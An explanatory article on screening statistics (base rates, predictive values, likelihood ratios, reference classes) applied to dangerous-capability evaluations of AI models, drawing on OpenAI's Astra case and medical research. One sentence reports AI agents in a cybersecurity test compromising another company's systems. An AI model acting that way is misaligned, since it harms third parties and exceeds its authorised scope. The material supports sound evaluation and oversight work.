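# Base rates, predictive values and false alarms in screening AI models for rare dangerous capabilities

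## What it means to screen an AI model for a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could substantially help cause severe harm, for instance by coaching a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems on its own. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release and sometimes during training. They bring in outside biologists, security experts, independent testing groups and government agencies for some of the work. The company has to put extra safeguards on the model after a positive result, or flag, but not after a negative, or clean, result.

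Screening can flag a harmless model, which then reaches its users late and with unnecessary restrictions, or clear a dangerous one, which can then be released without safeguards. Doctors face the same two errors when they screen apparently healthy people for a disease, and much of the vocabulary and arithmetic that medical statisticians have developed for dealing with these errors also applies to AI models.

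### From a test result to safeguards

Companies write down in advance which abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find one. Twelve companies had published such a document by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, described in words or numbers, at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

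OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is useful to examine in detail because the company had to act on the framework's highest level in 2026. The current version is Version 2, dated April 15, 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the existing definitions that September.

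OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with only a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment, it can complete the full engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. A High model needs tighter security, and it needs protections against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. For a Critical model,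 the guideline is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

Every covered model first takes automated tests that measure proxies for the capability in question. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best supporting software they have, to learn what a determined adversary could get the model to do. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour. It weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a single score, and OpenAI's leadership makes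 the final decision. The framework does not describe the tests in detail, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of Version 2, pointed out, so readers cannot judge from it how good the tests are.

In August 2026 the procedure flagged Astra, a model OpenAI was developing. After internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That was enough to trigger safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, tested the model in isolated environments, and strengthened protection of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

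In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the training data might have included material from the test, so it built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had the model work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and built working attacks from them. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

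The consequences were of several kinds:

- **Delay.** OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It also stopped some training for two weeks, but that pause followed a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised another company's systems, so not all of the lost time counts as the price of the flag.
- **Misuse protections.** OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor.
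- **Restricted access.** Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work at first.
- **Monitoring.** Automated checks now run whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI put the cost of its internal monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power spent on the activity under watch.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company continued training Astra, but at a smaller scale and under stricter controls, judged the new safeguards sufficient, and released the model on September 3.

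A mistaken clean result can also affect models derived from the one tested. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that the company distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

### Screening in the medical sense

In medicine, screening means giving a test to many people, most of whom do not have the condition, to decide who needs more tests or treatment. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, contrasts screening with diagnostic testing, which doctors regard as definitive. Screening tests are quicker, less expensive and less unpleasant than diagnostic tests, but they are well known to be imperfect.

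OpenAI's automated tests correspond to the screening test and its deep dives to the diagnostic one. Meta has a comparable arrangement. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff track a model's general skills during development and use them to decide when to test for specific risks. Once a model codes to a certain standard, for example, they would typically evaluate whether it poses a cybersecurity risk. The parallel with medical screening is inexact. A company tests a handful of models in a year, while a clinic sees thousands of patients, and the company may add safeguards before the deeper work is complete, as with Astra. A company's assessment combines scores with expert judgement, but it can still be treated as a single test, because it ends in one decision about safeguards and, as Trevethan notes, a battery of tests can count as one.

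Researchers assess a screening test by trying it on cases whose true condition they already know from a reference standard, the best available way of telling whether the condition is present. Reference standards used to be called "gold standards", but that term fell out of favour because they can be wrong too. A good reference standard is feasible in cybersecurity, since a working attack on a hardened system is close to what the threshold describes. In biology nobody can stage the real event, and the best substitute is an uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

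In an invented example, 1,000 AI models go through the same evaluation, and a perfect reference standard has shown that ten of them have a dangerous capability. The evaluation flags nine of those ten, along with 99 of the 990 models that lack the capability.

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Has the capability | Lacks the capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 9 correct flags | 99 false alarms | 108 |
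| **Clean result** | 1 missed detection | 891 correct clean results | 892 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

This table illustrates the basic terms. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of screened models that have the capability, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. It does not depend on the test. Sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that the evaluation flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of models without the capability that get a clean result, here 891 of 990, which is also 90%. A false alarm is a flag on a model that lacks the capability, and a missed detection is a clean result on a model that has it.

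Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated down a column, among models whose true state is already known. A company whose model has just been flagged knows the test result but not whether the model is dangerous. It needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged models that are dangerous, which is calculated along the top row and is far below 90%.

Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". OpenAI writes that it invests in evaluations with "high precision and high recall", which means that most flags should be right and few dangerous models should go undetected. It gives no figure for either. Sensitivity in particular is hard to measure without models known to have the dangerous capability, and OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra.

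### Screening models and filtering prompts

AI companies also screen what people type into their models and what the models do in response, and they use the same terms for it. Astra runs behind classifiers, which are automated checks that can slow or stop a task. OpenAI warned users that these may flag legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Such a false alarm interrupts one user's task, whereas a false alarm about a model burdens everyone who uses it and can delay its release for weeks.

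Misses differ in the same way. A harmful request that gets past a filter gives one attacker some help. If an evaluation misses a dangerous model, the company may never install the filter, because it is one of the safeguards that flagging the model would have triggered.

Figures for the two kinds of screening are easy to confuse. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate describes how the model handles a set of forbidden requests. It is not the sensitivity of the evaluation that rated Astra Critical, and neither can be calculated from the other. Similarly, OpenAI's rule says staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false positive. That alert concerns something a model has just done, rather than what it is able to do, which is the subject of a capability evaluation.

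### "Dangerous" as a line on a scale

The table has separate columns for models with and without the capability, but capability is a matter of degree. One model may explain a laboratory technique slightly better than a textbook, another may spot why an experiment failed, and a third may take a beginner most of the way to a working product. A company classifies models as "dangerous" or not by drawing a line somewhere on that scale. Doctors do the same with blood pressure, since there is no natural point at which it becomes a disease.

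The thresholds are worded in ways that let people disagree about whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI asks whether help is "meaningful", and Meta whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Excerpts collected by METR show that companies also set different thresholds. In late 2025, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that significantly help people who have basic technical training both to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and to deploy them. OpenAI's High threshold requires only help with creating the threat. Google DeepMind's is based on the additional harm expected when people with low to medium resources have the model's help. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

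Developers also change their thresholds over time. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in the company's work. Anthropic's first policy tied each capability level to a set of required protections, and the company substantially rewrote it in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

A capability threshold is also different from a cutoff. The threshold is a level of real capability, while the cutoff is the test score at or above which the evaluation flags a model. If a company lowers its cutoff, it will flag more models, but the number of dangerous models will stay the same. If it lowers the threshold, more models will count as dangerous, even though the models themselves haven't changed. In the invented example, a stricter threshold might leave three dangerous models among the 1,000, and a looser one might leave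 sixty, so a prevalence figure means little without a stated threshold.

How far a model is from the threshold also affects how bad an error is. In the table, a flag is a false alarm whether the model is just short of the threshold or has almost no knowledge of biology. Safeguards are mostly wasted on the latter, but they may do nearly as much good on a model just short of the threshold as on one just past it.

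## How far to believe a flag: predictive values and the base rate

In the invented example, the evaluation flagged 108 of the 1,000 models, but only nine of those had the dangerous capability, so the positive predictive value was 9 in 108, or 8.3%. The evaluation sorts 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the harmless ones correctly, but its predictive value is low because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. A 10% error rate among 990 harmless models gives 99 false alarms, while there are only ten dangerous models to flag correctly.

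Clean results look much more reliable than flags. Of the 892 models with a clean result, 891 lacked the capability, so the negative predictive value was 99.9%.

### From counts to a formula

The calculation also works with percentages. Multiplying the prevalence by the sensitivity gives the share of all screened models that earn a correct flag. Multiplying the share of harmless models by the false alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity, gives the share that set off a false alarm. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the positive predictive value. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give formulas for both predictive values. With *p* standing for prevalence, *sens* for sensitivity and *spec*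 for specificity, the first is:

Positive predictive value = (*p* × *sens*) / (*p* × *sens* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *spec*))

The second divides the correct clean results by all the clean results:

Negative predictive value = ((1 − *p*) × *spec*) / ((1 − *p*) × *spec* + *p* × (1 − *sens*))

In the example, the numerator of the first formula is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The denominator adds the false alarms, 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, for a total of 0.108. Dividing 0.009 by 0.108 gives 8.3% again.

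The next table keeps the evaluation the same and changes only the prevalence.

| Illustration: 10,000 models, 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Missed detections | Correct clean results | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevalence 50%** | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 500 | 4,500 | 90% |
| **Prevalence 10%** | 900 | 900 | 50% | 100 | 8,100 | 98.8% |
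| **Prevalence 1%** | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 10 | 8,910 | 99.9% |
| **Prevalence 0.1%** | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 1 | 8,991 | 99.99% |

A model flagged by this evaluation can be anything from almost certainly dangerous to almost certainly harmless, depending on how common the capability is. The number of flags is little help in judging how far to believe one. The evaluation flags 1,080 models at a prevalence of 1% and 1,008 at 0.1%, and it would still flag 1,000 if none of the models were dangerous.

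The negative predictive values need a similar correction. At 1% prevalence, someone who cleared every model without testing any would be right 99% of the time, so 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds. The remaining risk is more informative. One model in 100 is dangerous overall, compared with one in 892 among those with a clean result, so the risk after a clean result is about nine times lower. The 99.99% in the bottom row reflects the same ninefold reduction from a lower starting risk.

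Real medical tests show the same pattern. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a worked example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Only 2% of positive results are correct when five people in 10,000 are infected, compared with 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

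Much more accurate tests have the same problem if the condition is rare enough. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* (Navarrete, Correia and colleagues, 2015) uses figures from the brochure for a prenatal test that detects up to 99% of cases of three chromosomal conditions, with a false alarm rate as low as 0.1%. For Down syndrome, which affects about one birth in 800, a positive result is right 55% of the time. For a condition found in one birth in 6,000, it is right 14% of the time, and for one found in one birth in 16,000, 6% of the time. The brochure did not give parents any of these last three percentages.

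### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easier with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, meaning one dangerous model for every 99 harmless ones. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the capability is present, divided by its probability if the capability is absent. For a flag, that is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. For a clean result, it is one minus the sensitivity, divided by the specificity, here 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth.

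The rule follows from the counts. The number of correct flags is proportional to prevalence × sensitivity, and the number of false alarms to (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). The ratio of correct flags to false alarms is therefore the prior odds, prevalence / (1 − prevalence), times the likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

At 1% prevalence, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 99. A flag raises them to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so one flagged model in twelve is dangerous, the same 8.3% as before. A clean result lowers them to 1 to 891, matching the one missed detection and 891 correct clean results in the original example. A result with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it gives no information about whether the model is dangerous.

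Likelihood ratios do not depend on the prior probability, as *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025), a paper on the statistics of experiments, points out. This makes them useful where people disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous in the first place. Suppose that one member of a safety panel starts at 1% and another at 50%. After the same flag, the first should believe it is 8.3% likely that the model is dangerous and the second 90%. They can agree completely about the strength of the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions, so an evaluation report that gives only a conclusion hides where they differ. (Where a prior for an AI model could come from is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

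For a rare capability, the credibility of a flag depends mainly on how often harmless models trigger it. Catching every dangerous model instead of 90% of them would raise the likelihood ratio of a flag only from 9 to 10, and the positive predictive value at 1% prevalence from 8.3% to 9.2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise the likelihood ratio to 90 and the positive predictive value to almost 48%.

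All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the prevalence changes. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable for practical purposes, but note that they can vary with a study's design and population. This could easily happen with AI models. Models that know almost no biology are simple to clear, so a specificity measured on them will overstate the chance of clearing a new model just below the threshold.

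### The limit for rare outcomes

A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the prior odds against the capability. At 1% prevalence those odds are 99 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least 99 for a flag to be right half the time. An evaluation with 90% sensitivity would then need a false alarm rate of about 0.9%, or one harmless model in 110. A company that tests a handful of models a year cannot directly show that its false alarm rate is that low.

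Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general version. If a flag is to be right with probability *a* when the base rate is *p*, the likelihood ratio must be at least

(*a* / (1 − *a*)) × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)

For a flag to be right half the time, its true positive rate must be at least 9 times its false positive rate at a base rate of 10%, 19 times at 5%, and 99 times at 1%. For it to be right 90% of the time at a 1% base rate, the ratio must be at least 891. The bound applies to any yes-or-no classification, whether by a simple points system, a neural network or a human judge. Pollanen acknowledges that the mathematics is standard in epidemiology, but its application to the American courts is new.

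Courts there use risk assessment tools on more than a million defendants a year, and a "high risk" label can influence whether a defendant stays in jail until trial. In most jurisdictions, police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 for its "high risk" label to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6.

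The most direct evidence comes from a public dataset of 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, who were scored by COMPAS, a widely used risk-assessment tool. COMPAS labelled as high-risk 39.6% of those who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Overall, 17.3% reoffended violently, under a broader definition than the courts' usual one. Among those labelled high-risk, 47% did. With the same likelihood ratio, that share would be 18% at a base rate of 5%, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%.

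These lower figures are projections that assume COMPAS would separate people equally well under the narrower definition. They also rest on one county's arrest records, which depend on policing as well as behaviour. Still, moderate errors would not close the gap between a likelihood ratio of 4.3 and the 19 needed at a 5% base rate.

A more serious objection is that courts detain the people they consider most dangerous, so re-arrests among those released understate the true base rate. Pollanen replies that doubling the rate from 3% to 6% would still require a likelihood ratio of about 16. Rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies doesn't help either. It improves the stated probabilities but keeps people in the same order, so the likelihood ratio at each cutoff stays the same.

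The paper considers what happens when something other than real danger raises people's scores. In a constructed example, two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, and the tool catches 62.4% of the violent people in each. Police watch one group more closely, so its peaceful members pick up more arrests and other recorded "risk factors". The false alarm rate is 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed one, so 64% of the people flagged in the first group are violent, compared with 11% in the second. Test questions in the training data could similarly raise the scores of harmless AI models. More of them would then score above the cutoff, and any flag, even one on a dangerous model, would be weaker evidence of danger.

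AI evaluations can sometimes provide stronger evidence than the risk assessment tools used in courts. Those tools try to predict what a person will do months later from a criminal record, which is weak evidence, while evaluators can sometimes observe the capability itself. For example, OpenAI's Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built working attacks from them, which a model without advanced hacking ability would almost never manage. Such a result has a very high likelihood ratio, so even someone who began with a prior of one in a thousand should believe that the ability is real, although it may still be arguable whether it meets the wording of a threshold. A high score on a multiple-choice test about viruses is much weaker evidence, because a model may be able to pass the test without being able to help anyone in a laboratory.

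### The prevalence threshold

The positive predictive value does not fall at an even pace as a condition becomes rarer. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, looked for the point at which the fall becomes steep. On a graph of positive predictive value against prevalence, a reasonably good test gives a curve that is nearly flat at high prevalence and plunges towards zero at low prevalence. The prevalence threshold is where the curve bends most sharply. With sensitivity *a* and specificity *b*, it is

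(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

The expression simplifies to 1 / (1 + √LR), where LR is the likelihood ratio of a positive result. At this prevalence, positive predictive value falls by one percentage point for each percentage point that prevalence falls, and at lower prevalences it falls by more than one.

The illustrative evaluation has a likelihood ratio of 9, so its threshold is 25% prevalence, where three flags in four are correct. Balayla applied the formula to the nasal swab test for COVID-19, using a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and got a threshold of 9.3%. Because a smaller share of people had an active infection at any one time, Balayla concluded that a significant proportion of positive results were false.

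The threshold alone does not support that conclusion. At the threshold prevalence of 9.3%, about 91% of positive results from such a test would be correct, and at 5% prevalence, 83% still would be. Whether false positives are a serious problem depends on how far the prevalence is below the threshold and on who takes the test, because people with symptoms are more likely than average to be infected. The threshold adds no information beyond the likelihood ratio, but it is useful as a warning. When a model's prior is well below 25%, the curve for the illustrative evaluation is steep, so a modest disagreement about the prior makes a large difference to how far to believe a flag.

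### Base-rate neglect

Most people get this kind of problem wrong, even when they have all the necessary numbers. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1982, David Eddy told American physicians that 1% of women in a screening programme had breast cancer, that a mammogram detected 80% of cancers, and that it gave a false positive for just under 10% of healthy women. He asked them how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had cancer. About 95 out of 100 physicians said around 75%. The correct answer is between 7.5% and 8%, depending on how one rounds the false positive rate.

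The physicians' answer was close to the sensitivity, which suggests they mistook the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive for the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy. It overlaps with base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is. In AI evaluation, the equivalent mistake would be to hear that a test catches 90% of dangerous models and conclude that a flagged model is 90% likely to be dangerous.

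The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer acknowledges in the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* that Eddy's survey was informal. More systematic experiments have since confirmed that doctors do badly and shown that they disagree widely with one another. According to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 24 experienced physicians the figures for a colon cancer screening test. The probability of cancer after a positive result was about 5%, but the physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%.

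Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) reviewed 24 studies in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* In the 13 studies that reported how many participants correctly worked out the probability of disease, between 0% and 61% did so. Most errors after a positive result were overestimates. In one of the studies, 56% of participants thought a negative result made disease more likely.

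The problem persists. In a study published in November 2026, Hefter and colleagues gave eight such tasks to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the task, between 65% and 93% of participants answered wrongly. On a score that combined accuracy with confidence, the difference between physicians and students was not statistically significant, and in both groups confident wrong answers tended to outweigh confident right ones. The 19 specialists and senior doctors scored higher than the 11 junior doctors, but the groups were too small to settle whether experience helps.

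### Whether counts help

Gigerenzer's remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in an imagined group. Of 1,000 women, ten have breast cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. About 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. These counts make it fairly easy to see that only eight of the 103 women who test positive have cancer.

Stating the problem in counts helps. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave the colon cancer problem to another 24 physicians in this form, 16 got it right. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could solve the mammogram problem before they learned to translate percentages into counts, and 87% could afterwards. The 87% was measured soon after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether they could still solve the problem a year later.

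The average benefit across many experiments is smaller. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants found the right answer with percentages and 24% with counts. One reason most people still fail with counts, according to Weber and colleagues' own experiment, is that many convert them back to percentages, the format they know from school, and then get stuck. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those already good with numbers.

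Researchers have also tried diagrams, training and simple practice. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, argue from this work that people can learn to solve these problems in either format, and that counts help beginners but are not the only way to reach the answer. But according to *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, no single method has worked consistently across tasks and groups of people. Likelihood ratios do not clearly help a general audience. Whiting and colleagues found three studies in which the ratios made people's estimates more accurate and three in which they made them less accurate.

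None of these experiments involved people who evaluate AI models. Such people may be better with numbers than the average doctor, but the decisions also involve executives, officials and journalists, who probably can't all do the calculation in their heads, so it is safest to do it for them. For the illustrative evaluation, a report could say that about ten of every 1,000 models like this one would have the capability, and that the evaluation would flag nine of those and 99 of the others. This makes the ten sound like a measurement, but for AI models it is probably a guess. The report should say so and show how the answer changes if the guess is three or thirty.

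### Why a mostly wrong flag can still be useful

The evaluation is still useful even though eleven flags in twelve are false alarms, and a company would be wrong to ignore it. A flag raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 1% to 8.3%. In the original example, the 108 flagged models included nine of the ten dangerous ones, and a flagged model was about 74 times as likely to be dangerous as one with a clean result. A developer that could study only 108 models in depth would do far better to study those than 108 chosen at random, which would include about one dangerous model on average.

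Doctors reason this way about mammograms. Only about one woman in ten with a positive screening result has cancer, but a doctor who sent them all home without further tests would be negligent.

The positive predictive value alone is a poor guide to whether a test is useful. Monaghan and colleagues discuss a study of 2,162 men with raised levels of a protein associated with prostate cancer, in which researchers used a measure called PSA density to predict biopsy results. Of the men who tested positive, 26% had clinically significant cancer, three times the 8.3% in the AI example. But 23% of all the men in the study had it, so a positive result was nearly worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2. A negative result was more informative because it reduced the probability of cancer from 23% to about 4%. A flag that is right only 8.3% of the time can be better evidence than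 the positive result in this study.

Whether 8.3% is enough to act on depends on the action. Pollanen objects to jailing people on the strength of a label that is right about one time in nine, but this objection applies to decisions that demand high confidence in an individual case and doesn't rule out milder measures. Similarly, 8.3% might easily justify a few more weeks of testing or tighter security for a model's weights, but be too low to justify abandoning the model for good. The decision depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed detection, and a very large possible harm can justify precautions at probabilities much lower than 8.3%.

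OpenAI followed this kind of rule with Astra. Being unable to rule out a Critical ability was enough to trigger safeguards, and a model that probably lacks the ability can still meet that standard. Many flags under such a rule may therefore be false alarms, even if everyone has applied it correctly. It would be wrong to announce each flag as the discovery of a dangerous model, or to treat a run of false alarms as proof that the next flag will also be false.

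## What prevalence means when the things screened are AI models

The 1% prevalence in the invented example was an assumption. A company that has just tested a real model can't look up the prevalence. To estimate it, the company must first decide which models to count. Statisticians call this group the reference class, and the estimate can change greatly depending on which group the company chooses.

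### Which models to count

The widest group is every model that developers have published. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. By August 2026 there were 2.96 million public model repositories, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*.

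Counts limited to large models are much lower. The usual measure of size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reported in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to pick out models with "systemic risks". Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models above that level, and 22 more that were probably below it but might not be. Only about three notable models released in a typical year use more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run.

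The next table combines these real counts with the invented assumptions that ten models in each group have a dangerous capability and that the evaluation has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Group, with its real size in about mid-2025 | Prevalence if ten models have the capability (illustration) | Positive predictive value (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models on Hugging Face** (1.86 million) | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
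| **Epoch AI's full database** (about 3,700) | 0.27% | 2.4% |
| **Models above 10²³ FLOP** (324) | 3.1% | 22% |
| **Models above 10²⁵ FLOP** (33) | 30% | 80% |

On these figures, a flag could mean almost nothing or be right four times in five, depending on which group of models is screened. Part of the difference is an artefact of applying the same 10% false alarm rate to every group. For example, Laufer and colleagues found that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face detects explicit images, and such a model would never set off an alarm about biological weapons.

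Suppose an evaluator tests 330 language models, ten of them dangerous, and gets nine correct flags and 32 false alarms. Adding a million image detectors to the count cuts the prevalence from 3% to 0.001% but also raises the specificity from 90% to 99.997%. The same 41 models are flagged, so the positive predictive value stays at 22%. It is a mistake to combine figures from different groups, such as the prevalence among all published models and a specificity measured on advanced ones.

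The most useful group is therefore the models that a developer would put through the evaluation. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) similarly defined "frontier" models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities, whether or not they do. They chose "could" because many of their proposed precautions apply before anyone knows which models have them.

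A group defined by training compute goes out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about two dozen models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and its median forecast is 165 by the end of 2028. By then many of them will be ordinary. A group defined by skill stays useful longer, but it can lead to counting the same evidence twice. If the group is "models that beat most virologists at troubleshooting experiments" and the evaluation is a virology test, a high score both puts a model in the group and flags it.

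The narrowest group is a single model family. In July 2026 OpenAI released three models together, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes their tests and safeguards, rates all three High in biology and cybersecurity. None reached High in AI self-improvement, and none reached Critical in biology or cybersecurity. The prevalence in this family is therefore 100% or zero, depending on the capability and threshold.

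These are counts of flags, however, and some flags may be false alarms. Epidemiologists can work back from the share of positive results to the prevalence:

Prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In the original example, the evaluation flagged 10.8% of models, so the prevalence is (0.108 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 1%. If it flagged three models out of three, the same formula would give 112.5%, which is impossible. The correction requires a large group of models and well-measured error rates, and developers of advanced models have neither.

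### Few models, many of them relatives

Even 33 models make a small sample. If none of them had a dangerous capability, the underlying rate could still be as high as 8.7%, because at that rate one such sample in twenty would contain no model with the capability. This calculation assumes that each model is an independent draw, which is far from true.

Developers often make new models by altering old ones. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of one IBM model over five generations. Some were fine-tunes, which had extra training, and others were quantizations, which store the same model in less precise numbers. The largest families are far bigger. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to a 2026 report that Constellation Research quotes.

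Related models tend to be alike. Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, although they compared descriptions, such as licence, language and task, rather than abilities. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) provides more relevant evidence. Its experiments, including one on 143 models in a single Qwen family, indicate that a language model's ancestry helps predict its performance.

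Survey statisticians have a formula for how much independent information a group of relatives contains. If there are *n* models and the correlation between any two is *r*, the group is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent models. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the 147 members of the IBM family would be worth two. With 0.1 they would be worth about nine.

Models from rival companies are not fully independent, since they learn from much of the same public internet. If the questions from a biology test leaked online, several companies' models could score above the cutoff because they had trained on those questions. Ten flags from ten companies would then look like strong evidence that the capability had become common, even though all ten could be false alarms caused by the same leak.

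Whether to count related models separately depends on what the count is for. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. Counting them once makes sense for estimating a rate, but further training can add a dangerous capability, so a company still has to decide on safeguards for each version.

### From rare to routine

The prevalence of conditions screened for in medicine usually changes slowly, but the share of leading AI models with a given capability can go from near zero to near one in a few years. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Two years later, multiple companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons,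 according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

OpenAI's releases show the pattern within one company. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was OpenAI's first product with a High rating in biology. A year later, even the small, fast members of the GPT-5.6 family had that rating. Cybersecurity followed the same pattern. The GPT-5 models fell short of High in August 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, released in March 2026. By July, the whole GPT-5.6 family had those safeguards. Astra's Critical rating in September started the pattern again with a rarer capability.

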